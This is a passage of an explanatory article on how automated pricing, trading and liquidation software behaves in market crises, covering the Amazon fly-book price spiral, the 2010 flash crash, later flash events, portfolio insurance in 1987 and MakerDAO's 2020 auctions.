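# How automated pricing, trading and allocation agents behave in crises and sudden demand shocks

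## What are automated economic agents, and why is a crisis different for them?

An automated economic agent is software that sets prices, trades securities or allocates goods without a person approving each decision. Airlines use it to set fares, banks and brokers use it to buy and sell shares, and supermarkets use it to decide how much stock each shop receives. Some of this software has run for decades. People rarely notice it except when a share price collapses and recovers within minutes, or when a shortage sends an online price to many times its usual level. Since about 2022, developers have also built trading agents on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and some of these now handle real money.

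### Kinds of agent and ways of building them

A pricing agent decides what to charge, like the program a small Amazon shop uses to reprice its goods. A trading agent decides what to buy or sell, how much and when, like the program that trades shares and bonds to keep a pension account close to its target mix. An allocation agent decides who gets something scarce. When a passenger orders a car through a ride-hailing app, an allocation agent picks the driver and a pricing agent sets the fare.

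Agents also differ in how they are built, and the simplest follow fixed rules. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, cites a Financial Times report that sellers could buy software to keep their prices a set amount, such as $1, below their rivals'. Anyone who reads one such rule can tell in advance what it will do, but not how it will interact with another. The same report described programs that analyse data to find the price most likely to win a prominent place on the site. The developer of such a program supplies past prices and sales, and a statistical procedure fits a model of how one depends on the other. The model's reliability depends on the range of conditions the data covers.

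Another type is the language-model agent, in which a large language model makes the decisions. In the trading app of the American broker Robinhood, for example, a customer can describe a strategy in ordinary words and have a model carry it out. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) contrasts such agents with conventional trading algorithms, noting that a language model can read news and other text and adapt to what it reads. Because the instructions are in prose and the model fills in the rest when it makes each decision, nobody can look up in advance what the agent will do in a particular crash.

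### Objective, signals, actions, limits

Each of these agents has an objective, signals it reads, actions it can take, and limits on those actions. Repricing programs on Amazon's marketplace are a clear example, which *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) studied from outside the company. The objective of most of these programs was to win the "Buy Box", the slot on a product page that makes one seller the default, and through which 82% of sales went. For signals, Amazon offered sellers a near-real-time feed of the 20 lowest prices for a product. The action was a price change, which Amazon allowed every 20 minutes. The limits were less balanced, because Amazon's fees gave every seller a reason to set a price floor, below which each sale loses money, but the objective gave no similar reason to set a ceiling.

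Chen and colleagues looked for pricing programs by recording the sellers of 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes over four months in 2014 and 2015. They identified 543 sellers whose prices tracked a target, such as the lowest rival price. These sellers won the Buy Box more often than others, even when they were not the cheapest, but the products they sold also had markedly more volatile prices. The sample is old and covers only best-sellers, so it can't be used to estimate the share of all sellers who used such programs.

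*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes a language-model trading agent as a loop. The model takes in market data and stored experience, reasons about them and proposes an action. Another component turns the action into orders subject to risk limits, and the agent stores the result in memory for the next round.

It matters a great deal where the limits sit in that loop. A developer can write "never lose more than 5%" into the model's instructions and rely on the model to apply it, or can put the limit into separate code that blocks any order that breaks it. Wang and Saxena examined the released code of seven academic designs and found that none had a stop-loss (an order to sell once the price falls to a chosen level) or a cap on the size of a holding in code outside the model. These are research designs, but builders of real systems copy them.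 Robinhood does keep some limits outside the model. According to Robinhood (2026), an agent can reach only the money in a dedicated account, and the customer approves every trade unless they turn approval off. While approval is on, the software is strictly speaking an adviser and falls outside the definition at the start of this section.

### What a crisis changes

A crisis first causes distribution shift, a change that makes current conditions unlike the data on which someone built or tuned a system. Suppose a shop's pricing model has learned from three years of sales that cutting the price of bottled water by 5% raises sales by 8%. In the week of a hurricane warning, people buy water at any price, and that relation disappears. The model still produces a price to the cent, with no sign that the relation behind it no longer holds. Fixed rules are also exposed, though less visibly. The rule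 "Stay $1 below the cheapest rival" makes sense only as long as the rival's price is related to what the goods cost. Language models are a less clear case. Their training text includes many accounts of past crashes, which a model fitted to three calm years lacks, but these accounts are not the same as records of trading through a crash.

Markets also drift in ordinary times, as Xia and colleagues stress, and developers periodically refit their models to keep up. In a crisis there is usually no time to refit and, at first, no data from the new conditions to refit them on.

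A crisis also makes the interests of the agent's owner and the public diverge. In a normal week on Amazon, competition keeps the two roughly aligned. Chen and colleagues found that, of the features they could observe, a low price mattered most for winning the Buy Box, so a program that tries to win it also keeps prices down. Once rivals have sold out, the program no longer has to compete, and the same objective, which never included the public's interest, leads it to charge whatever desperate buyers will pay, as happened with some goods on Amazon early in the pandemic. Economists disagree about how much harm such price rises do, since high prices can also draw in supply.

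Something similar happens with market makers, the traders in financial markets who continuously offer both to buy and to sell, and who earn the gap between the two prices. Their offers give everyone else liquidity, which is the ability to buy or sell a lot quickly without moving the price much. In a panic, nearly all the orders a market maker receives are sales, and it loses money on each purchase as the price keeps falling. Software that protects its owner will widen the gap or stop quoting. That is prudent for the firm, but it hurts everyone who needs to sell and makes the third change worse.

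The third change is feedback: the agents' own actions move the prices that they read. Some feedback is always present, but its strength depends on liquidity, and a simple model shows how sharply. Say that trading programs together sell *N* shares for every 1% that the price falls, and that the market can absorb *D* shares before the price falls another 1%. Write *k* for *N*/*D*. An initial fall of *x* per cent then sets off sales that push the price down by a further *kx*, those losses set off sales worth *k*²*x*, and so on. If *k* is below one, the total fall is

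*x* (1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = *x* / (1 − *k*).

If *N* is 20,000 shares and *D* is 200,000, *k* is 0.1 and a fall of 1% ends up as 1.1%, a barely noticeable difference. If market makers withdraw until *D* is 25,000, *k* rises to 0.8 and the same shock ends up as a fall of 5%. If *D* drops to 20,000 or below, the sum has no limit, and the price keeps falling until the programs run out of shares, bargain hunters arrive, or an exchange halts trading. The programs follow the same rule in all three cases. Real markets are much messier, but a loop of this general kind is a large part of most explanations of the flash crash of May 2010, which briefly wiped out nearly a trillion dollars.

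Developers usually test a trading agent with a backtest, which hides the effect. They replay recorded prices and let the agent trade against them. The agent's trades can't change those prices, so *k* is zero by construction. Simpler frictions often go unreported too. Of the 80 systems whose trading results Xia and colleagues reviewed most closely, 33 did not report explicit transaction costs.

### A $23 million book about flies

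Runaway feedback can occur without a crisis. In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the Berkeley biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to Amazon for a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology from 1992. Eisen's *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* reports that there were 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. The more expensive new copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

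Eisen kept watching and worked out both pricing rules, in notes that Adweek quoted. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each rule is reasonable by itself. Undercutting a rival by 0.17% wins the buyers who sort by price. A 27% markup would suit a seller who had no copy in stock and would have to buy the rival's to fill an order.

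Together they multiply. If bordeebook's price is *p* at the start of a round, profnath goes to 0.9983*p* and bordeebook then to 1.270589 × 0.9983*p*, which is 1.2684*p*. Every round adds about 27%, and after *n* rounds the price is the starting price times 1.2684 to the power *n*. Starting from the $35.54 of the cheapest used copy:

| Rounds | bordeebook's price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $35.54 |
| 10 | $383 |
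| 20 | $4,130 |
| 30 | $44,500 |
| 40 | $480,000 |
| 50 | $5.2 million |
| 56 | $21.6 million |
| 57 | $27.3 million |

The peak of $23,698,655.93 falls between the last two rows, at 56.4 rounds, or about eight weeks at one round a day. The starting price is an assumption, because $35.54 was the price of a used copy and the runaway prices were for new ones, but starting at $100 would save only about four rounds. The later part of the climb doesn't depend on this assumption, since ten rounds from the first observed price of $2,198,177.95 come to within about $40 of the peak. The climb ended on 18 April when, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath noticed and lowered the price.

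As in the falling market above, a loop whose factor exceeds one grows until something outside stops it. Here each rise was 1.2684 times the one before. If bordeebook had added 0.1% instead of 27%, the factor would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have drifted slowly down. Neither seller could have checked this beforehand, because the factor is the product of the two sellers' multipliers and each seller knew only its own.

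A price ceiling requires no such knowledge. If bordeebook had capped its price at $100, the cap would have taken effect in the fifth round and profnath would have settled at $99.83. Even a cap set carelessly at $1,000 would have taken effect in the fifteenth. One seller's cap is enough to stop both prices from rising, because the other price is always a fixed multiple of the capped one. A ceiling does not find the right price, however. Both copies would have stayed near $100 whether or not anyone thought the book was worth that much, so a sensible seller would also want an alert when the cap takes effect.

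### How far firms and investors use AI agents now

The best recent count for finance comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that replied, 105 answered the detailed questions about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the share of those firms using each kind of agent. The shares overlap because one firm can run several kinds. About 80% had agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% used agents for tasks such as executing trades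 or initiating payments, or expected to in the coming year.

The firms reported on themselves, and the two regulators do not claim that the results represent the whole industry. Still, the results fit what large trading houses tell the press. According to a Financial Times report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *英国央行调查* (2026), JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. This presumably refers to the newer kind of AI, since firms like these have run trading algorithms for years. In a global survey from April, described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), 52% of financial firms were trying out agentic AI. In the British survey, 94% of firms had a firmwide policy or set of principles, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems.

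Private investors have gone further than the banks. Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own AI agents in May 2026, and by 29 September more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agent trading. The company counted almost 30 million uses of its tools by agents each day, though this presumably includes price lookups as well as trades. It then announced agents inside the app itself. Users can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models for these agents (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*).

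Agent accounts hold little money so far. On Robinhood's October results call, the chief executive said they held over $250 million, against nearly $400 billion on the whole platform, according to 金融界's Chinese transcript, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about 0.06% of the total, or roughly $1,700 an account. Agents on this scale could hardly disrupt the market for a large company's shares, though they might disrupt the market for a thinly traded one. In November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that increasingly autonomous agents could amplify volatility and liquidity pressures as their use spreads, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

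All these figures concern AI agents and leave out most of the older trading software, which follows fixed rules or simple statistical models. That software has long sent orders to exchanges without human approval, and it was in use during several market crashes.

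## What did trading algorithms do in flash crashes?

A flash crash is a steep fall in price that largely reverses within minutes or hours. The crash of 6 May 2010 is the best documented because it began in the E-mini market, where investigators could trace every trade to an account. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Big investors use it to raise or cut their exposure to the whole share market in a single trade. In May 2010, each contract represented a little over $50,000 of shares.

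### 6 May 2010, step by step

Bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reproduces the main passages of an account that staff at the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published that autumn. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted protection in case the shares it owned fell.

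Every minute the program set a target of selling 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had just traded. It ignored the price and how long the sale was taking. On most days a rule like this works well, because a seller who accounts for a small share of trading seldom moves the price much. But the rule is based on the assumption that a busy market can absorb a lot of selling, and in a panic volume rises while willing buyers disappear.

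Between 2:32 and 2:45, the program sold about five times as fast as it would have at the trading volume of the previous three days. On those days, about 2.4 million contracts changed hands in each 405-minute session, or some 5,900 a minute. Selling 9% of that volume would have meant about 530 contracts a minute, and the whole sale would have taken well over two hours. Instead, the program sold about 35,000 contracts in those 13 minutes, or 2,600 a minute.

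Some of the early buyers were investors who wanted to keep the contracts. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit when the same thing has two prices. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis, which had become cheap, and simultaneously sold the shares in the index or a fund that holds them all. This spread the selling from futures to shares within minutes, although the mutual fund company was selling only futures.

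High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, also bought. They try to hold very little at any time, so they soon had as many contracts as they wanted and began to sell, often to one another. According to the regulators, in the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27 these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

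Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, describes how this trading fed back into the fund's program. Each time fast traders passed 100 contracts among themselves, the program could sell nine more a minute later. Say that the market would trade *B* contracts a minute without the program, and that each contract the program sells leads to *c* contracts of trading as others pass it on. The program's rate of sale *S* then settles where

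*S* = 0.09 (*B* + *cS*), or *S* = 0.09*B* / (1 − 0.09*c*).

The loop makes the program about 10% faster if *c* is 1 and 82% faster if *c* is 5. If *c* is above about 11, the program keeps speeding up until it has nothing left to sell. The true value of *c* for that afternoon is hard to establish because alarm elsewhere was also raising *B*.

By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy E-minis totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace, the fund's program alone would have used them up in about 25 seconds. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to climb.

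CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, noted that shares in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after the futures had hit their low. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed its trading in those shares, and orders moved to other venues that may have had fewer buyers. Many of the orders came from ordinary customers, and many were stop-losses, which sell at whatever price is available once triggered. Some could be filled only at "stub quotes", bids as low as a cent that market makers had posted to satisfy a rule and never expected to honour. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its level before the drop, and most shares had recovered too.

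### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and his co-authors had records that identified the buyer's and seller's accounts in every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, more than 15,000 accounts in all. The market has no official market makers and nobody has to keep quoting, so they sorted the accounts by behaviour. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash, ended those days with a net position averaging no more than 5% of its trading volume, and stayed close to that position from minute to minute. They labelled the 16 most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, Market Makers. The sorting used only the days before the crash, so an account that behaved oddly on 6 May stayed in its group.

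The 16 fast accounts made up 34% of trading volume on the first three days and 29% on the day of the crash. They still traded many more contracts than usual that day, because total volume had more than doubled. But their combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the slower market makers' combined position stayed within 1,500. Both were small compared with the 75,000 contracts the fund wanted to sell.

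Kirilenko and colleagues drew their main finding from a regression, a statistical fit of how each group's holdings changed from second to second as the price moved. During the fall, this relation changed for the slower market makers but stayed nearly the same as on the previous days for the fast traders, with only one term shifting.

Whether the fast traders contributed to the crash depends on what they usually did. On ordinary days they were quick to take the last contracts on offer just before the price moved. They accounted for 34% of all buying against sellers' standing offers, but 58% in the last 100 contracts before a price rise and only 15% in the first 100 after it. Their selling around price falls followed nearly the same pattern. In a deep market this costs slower traders little, since the smallest price step is $12.50 on a contract worth over $50,000. When buyers are running out,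 the same habit means selling to the last of them. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier in the decline, and the price dropped sharply at the same time. The slower market makers kept theirs until after the pause.

Prices and holdings affect each other within the same second, so the study does not claim that these sales caused the drop. It also covers only completed trades, not orders that traders posted and then cancelled, so it cannot measure how fast each group withdrew its offers.

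### The dispute over the cause

At a conference soon after the regulators' findings came out, most of the investors, traders and exchange officials present doubted that the fund's single order had been responsible for the crash, according to WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain*. They blamed one another instead, with theories that ranged from market makers who stopped making markets to small investors' stop-loss orders. The doubt has some basis, since the whole order was only about 3% of an ordinary day's volume. Nanex, a data company, also argued that the fund's program only posted offers and waited, and never sold at the prices buyers were bidding. But the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the program's own trades and found that about half of its orders waited for buyers and half sold at once.

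The account-level data indicate that the sale mattered more than its share of the day's volume suggests. During the fall, investors who were cutting their positions sold 33,944 more contracts than investors who were adding to theirs bought. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in the same minutes, so excluding it leaves the other investors' buying and selling roughly balanced. This doesn't show what would have happened without the program, since the others would have acted differently, but it fits poorly with the view that the order was incidental.

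Still, the sale alone was not enough to cause the crash. According to the regulators, the program kept selling until about 2:51, so it sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes while the price was rising. It was following the same rule and selling faster than before, but buyers had come back. In *Crash Cart*, Bart Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, drew a similar lesson from the regulators' findings. He wrote that "there was no one culprit" and pointed to a market that was short of buyers before the program shocked it.

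In April 2015 American authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, an individual trader in west London, of contributing to the crash of 6 May 2010. They charged him with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply and demand. Sarao's program posted large orders to sell E-minis slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price came near. The CFTC alleged that on the day of the crash these orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and at times made up 20% to 29% of all standing sell orders. Traders whose software read the order book, the list of standing orders, would have seen far more sellers than there were. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

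The plea does not settle whether the spoofing caused the crash. Sarao used the same method on many other days without one, and according to the authorities' timeline, he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. The records that Kirilenko's group used omit orders that never trade, so they can't answer the question. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined the order book in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017) and concluded that Sarao was unlikely to have been the cause. The spoofing may have helped to reduce the number of buyers earlier in the day. But the better explanation for the fall itself is still a seller indifferent to price in an already fragile market, with fast traders making it worse for a minute or two.

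### Treasuries in 2014 and sterling in 2016

If the fund's program had been essential, flash crashes should need a large and careless seller. Two later episodes suggest that they don't.

On 15 October 2014 prices in the market for US government debt made a similar swing in the opposite direction, rising sharply and then mostly falling back. Traders follow this market through yields, the annual return to a buyer, which fall when prices rise. Between 9:33 and 9:39 a.m. the yield on the ten-year Treasury note fell from 2.02% to 1.86%, equivalent to a price rise of roughly 1.4%, and by 9:45 it was back at 1.99%. A 1.4% move in a day is ordinary for a share, but this is one of the most heavily traded markets in the world, and there was no news at the time. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but judging by past releases they should have moved the yield by only about 0.02 percentage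 points.

The *Joint Staff Report* (2015) by the U.S. Department of the Treasury and four other agencies found no large order behind the move. No type of trader changed its net position much during those 12 minutes. Trading volume was six to ten times its usual level, while the quantity of standing orders fell to about 20% of normal.

Banks and fast trading firms withdrew in different ways. The banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a time offered few or no Treasuries for sale on the main electronic platforms. The fast firms kept the gap narrow but offered smaller amounts. They normally supplied most of the standing orders, so their cuts accounted for most of the drop in those orders. Someone buying a small amount would hardly have noticed, but someone who needed $100 million of ten-year notes at once would have had to pay prices far above the best one displayed.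 Some traders switched off their automated quoting and went back to trading by hand or by phone.

Fast firms also pushed the price up. They did about 74% of the trading in the notes themselves during the rise, and many of their programs bought aggressively while others sold to whoever wanted to buy. Staff at the U.S. Department of the Treasury and its partner agencies looked at individual algorithms and found that most of the aggressive purchases enlarged a position the algorithm already had. The programs making those purchases were betting on the rise, not hedging by buying back securities they owed from earlier sales. "Fast traders" is therefore too broad a category for deciding who helped and who harmed, because one program at a firm can help while another does harm.

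Sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, and regained much of the loss within minutes. In *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), the Markets Committee of the Bank for International Settlements, a forum of central bank officials, also found no single cause, but attributed much of the fall to the time of day. New York had finished for the day, Asia was just starting, and few people who knew the sterling market well were working. Traders who were hedging options sold sterling into this thin market, and stop-loss sales followed. The futures exchange then paused trading in sterling contracts, and some banks' programs, which used the futures price to set their own, stopped quoting. An article about the French president's hard line on Brexit circulated only after the fall had begun.

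| | Share futures, 2010 | US Treasuries, 2014 | Sterling, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the move | Share indices fell a further 5% to 6% | Ten-year yield fell 0.16 points | About 9% against the dollar |
| Conditions just before | Worry about Europe, buyers scarce | Weak retail sales, standing orders shrinking for an hour | Quietest hour of the day, worry about Brexit |
| Single large order | Yes | None found | None found |
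| Standing orders at the worst point | Under 1% of the morning's buy orders | About 20% of normal | Close to none for a short time |

In all three cases, liquidity was already poor before the steepest move and fell further during it. Programs also reacted to what other programs had just done, through changes in volume or prices or the loss of a reference price. The triggers and the damage varied. In 2010 some shares briefly sold for a cent, while Treasury prices moved through every step without jumping and the platforms cancelled no trades. Treasuries probably fared better partly because of the fast firms that kept offering them throughout, though in small amounts.

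Thin liquidity is a better warning sign than a large order, and a trading agent can observe it directly. The fund's selling program in 2010 measured trading volume. If it had measured the standing orders to buy instead, it would have slowed down as they disappeared.

### Markets that moved on false news

Software that reads headlines can set off a sharp move even in a calm, deep market. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.9% in about three minutes, a paper loss of about $136 billion. The Associated Press and the White House denied the report at once, and the index returned to its earlier level within about ten minutes of the tweet.

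A false headline on 7 April 2025 had a much larger effect. Shares had been falling for days because of President Trump's new tariffs. Shortly after 10 a.m. in New York, posts on X claimed that the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause in the tariffs for every country except China. The television channel CNBC and the news agency Reuters repeated the claim. The S&P 500, which had been down by more than 4% that morning, was soon up by more than 3%, adding over $2 trillion to the value of its companies. The White House called the report fake news, and most of the gain had disappeared about half an hour after the first posts.

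It is uncertain how much of either move came from software. The speed of the 2013 move suggests that programs scanning text for words like "explosions" played a part, but people trade on headlines too, and the 2025 headline was also on television.

The buyers of 2025 also acted reasonably. If a real pause would lift the market by 10% and a trader thinks the report has a 50% chance of being true, the shares are immediately worth 5% more, and anyone who waits for confirmation will have to pay the full 10% more. Two days later Trump announced a 90-day pause that excluded China, and the S&P 500 closed up 9.5%. Acting before checking can be the right policy for each trader, even though together they move the whole market on a rumour. Both errors lasted about as long as it took for someone with authority to deny the story. A false report of an explosion was easy to deny, but a remark about what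 a president might be considering took longer.

### When fast traders supply liquidity

The same kinds of programs have also steadied markets under stress. On 6 May 2010, the fast traders were among the first to buy what the fund was selling. In the Treasury market in 2014, fast traders' programs as a group sold through standing offers while the price rose and bought through standing bids while it fell, as market makers should. Staff at the Treasury and the other agencies thought this was a likely reason prices never jumped.

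*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (2018), by Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues, examined many small episodes in which shares on the Nasdaq exchange made their sharpest short-term moves. When a single share moved violently, high-frequency traders on average took the other side of slower traders' orders. When several shares did so at once, they took more liquidity than they supplied. The study found little sign that high-frequency traders had caused the moves.

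Limits on risk would produce this pattern. A firm that buys one falling share can offset the danger by selling similar ones, so the purchase uses little of its risk limit. If everything is falling, the firm has nothing to offset the purchase with, and all its positions draw on the same capital at once. The ceiling of 4,000 contracts in 2010 looks like such a limit. A model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang reaches a similar result from costs alone. In the model, being always present in a market is expensive, so market makers choose a capacity that is too small for a rare surge of selling, and a crash can follow without any bad news.

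In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, investors around the world spent weeks selling what they could to raise cash. Algorithms in currency markets coped fairly well. The same Markets Committee that had studied sterling reported in *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020) that customers made more use of execution algorithms, which split a large order into small pieces and trade them gradually. Banks had become reluctant to quote a price for a large trade as a whole, and the algorithms gave customers another way to complete it. Many of these algorithms place standing orders and wait, so they supply some liquidity as well as using it.

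In US Treasuries, the high-speed trading firms gave the market less support. They stayed active, but their share of trading on electronic platforms fell as the stress continued, and the quantities on offer shrank to a small fraction of normal. These firms aim to end each day holding almost nothing, so they could do little to absorb weeks of selling by investors. The Federal Reserve became the main buyer, purchasing more than $1 trillion of Treasuries that spring.

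## What happens when software must sell after a loss?

Many investors buy with borrowed money, and their lenders usually have the right to sell the holdings if losses grow too large. When software makes that sale automatically, it is called a forced liquidation. The sale happens after prices have already fallen. The borrower cannot stop it, whereas the mutual fund company that sold futures in May 2010 could have stopped its program at any moment.

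### The arithmetic of a forced sale

Suppose Ann holds shares worth 100 and owes 80, so her own stake, or equity, is 20. Her broker requires equity of at least 20% of her holdings. If the price falls by 5%, her shares are worth 95 and she still owes 80. Her equity is now 15, enough for holdings of only 75. The broker's software therefore sells 20 of shares, about a fifth of her holdings, and uses the money to cut her debt to 60.

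The size of the sale depends on how much the lender lets Ann borrow. Let *L* be the highest permitted ratio of holdings to equity, which is five here. If the price of holdings worth *A* falls by a fraction *f*, equity drops by *fA* and permitted holdings drop by *LfA*. The price fall has already reduced the holdings by *fA*, so she must sell the remaining (*L* − 1)*fA*. For Ann that is 4 × 0.05 × 100, or 20. A trader at a limit of two would have had to sell 5, and one at a limit of ten, 45.

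Ben also holds 100 but owes only 75. After the 5% fall his equity is 20 out of 95, or 21%, so he doesn't have to sell. But if every 10 of sales pushes the price down by 1%, Ann's sale takes off another 2%. Ben's shares are then worth 93.1, his equity is 18.1, or 19.4%, and he must sell 2.6. Ann's remaining shares have lost value too, so she must sell another 6. These sales lower the price by a further 0.86%, which forces both of them to sell again. Each round of sales is smaller than the last, and the price settles about 9% below where it started, although the original shock was only 5%.

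This is the feedback loop described earlier for falling markets, with *k* at about 0.6 once both are selling. Two more borrowers like Ben would push *k* above one. Stop-losses can start the same loop without any debt, and in one simulation they made crashes worse.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

The first large case involving software did not involve lenders. In the 1980s many pension funds adopted "portfolio insurance", a strategy that used a computer model to set how much of their money to keep in shares and reduced that proportion as the market fell. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, reported that a typical model called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall. That is about 2% for each 1% fall, half of Ann's rate, but the strategy covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares.

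People still had to carry out the models' instructions, and they fell behind. By the evening of Friday 16 October, the market had dropped about 10% in three days. Under their models, portfolio insurers should have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could foresee the remaining sales and sold ahead of them. On Monday the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, while portfolio insurers sold nearly $6 billion of shares and futures. The Brady report blamed "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" and an "illusion of liquidity", because each fund had planned on selling easily in a falling market, which only works if few others have the same plan.

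The CFTC (1988), which ran the other main inquiry, disagreed. It argued in its final report that such a cascade could explain at most a brief and limited realignment of prices, which followed from a general change in what investors thought shares were worth. London prices were down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, which supports this view. But on Tuesday, when the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading and so cut off most of the insurers, the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes, and it began falling again after the futures reopened. This is weak evidence that the insurers' selling pushed prices down, because the suspension changed other things too. The insurers probably did not start the fall but made it a good deal steeper.

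### MakerDAO, March 2020

MakerDAO is a lending system that automated the sale itself. It runs as a set of programs on Ethereum, a public ledger maintained by thousands of computers. A borrower locks up ether, Ethereum's currency, in a "vault" and receives Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar. For example, someone might lock up $150 of ether to get 100 Dai. If the ether loses too much value, the programs seize it and auction it for Dai to pay off the debt.

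In early 2020 each Maker auction had two phases. Bidders first offered rising amounts of Dai for the whole lot, until a bid covered the debt plus a penalty. They then competed to accept the least ether for that sum, and the vault's owner got back the rest. Most bidders were bots, which Maker calls keepers. Competition was thin even in normal conditions. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) found an average of 2.6 bids per auction.

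On 12 March 2020, as the pandemic hit markets everywhere, ether fell 43%, from $194 to $111, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*. Ethereum can process only so many transactions at a time, and those offering the highest fees go first, so bids whose fees were too low waited or failed. Consensys' *How the Ethereum blockchain network performed during the global market shocks* reports average fee rates of 78 and 85 gwei (billionths of an ether per unit of computation) on 12 and 13 March, compared with about 12 in the following days.

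MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) reports that four keepers were active at the time. Technical problems, made worse by the congestion, stopped the Maker Foundation's own bot from bidding for several hours. Another ran out of Dai. Each bid locked up the bidder's Dai, and a winner had to sell the ether for more Dai before bidding again. The other two keepers began bidding just above zero, and in many auctions nobody outbid them.

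Dai was scarce partly because borrowers were buying it to repay their loans before the programs seized their ether. A later revision of *(In)Stability for the Blockchain* (2019) reports that these borrowers paid premiums of about 10%. Each repayment made Dai more expensive for the next borrower and for the keepers, which created a second spiral.

If the programs seized $140 of ether against a debt of 100 Dai and a penalty of 13 Dai, a competitive auction would have returned about $27 of ether to the owner. A winning bid of zero gave the bidder all the ether and the owner nothing, and it left Maker with 100 unbacked Dai in circulation. The crash triggered 4,447 auctions on about 1,200 vaults and left Maker about 5.4 million Dai short. To cover the shortfall, Maker created 20,980 new MKR, the token whose holders govern the system, and auctioned them for 5.3 million Dai, which diluted existing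 holders' stakes.

*Flash Crash for Cash* (2021) treats the congestion as an attack by people who flooded the network with worthless transactions. MakerDAO said there was too little evidence to confirm or rule this out. The auctions were vulnerable either way, because they accepted any price and relied on other bidders turning up.

MKR holders soon voted to change the auction settings, including lengthening auctions to six hours, and to accept USDC, a dollar-backed token, as collateral. Longer auctions give rivals time to beat a zero bid, but they also expose bidders to price moves while they wait. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* attributes some liquidators' losses to such moves.

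*StableSims* (2022) describes a later redesign that dealt with both problems. The auction now starts at a price based on current market data, and the price falls until someone buys. The buyer pays and receives the ether at once, and can borrow the Dai and repay it within the same transaction, so a keeper no longer needs a large stock of Dai. If the price drops too far, the auction has to restart, so a lone bidder can no longer take the ether for nothing.

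### Crypto futures, 10 October 2025

Most crypto trading by value is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Some exchanges allow positions of up to 125 times a trader's collateral. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 for a $10,000 position. The exchange starts to liquidate the position after a 9% fall, when $100 of collateral remains. If it finds buyers only at 12% below the starting price, the loss is $1,200, and someone else has to cover the missing $200.

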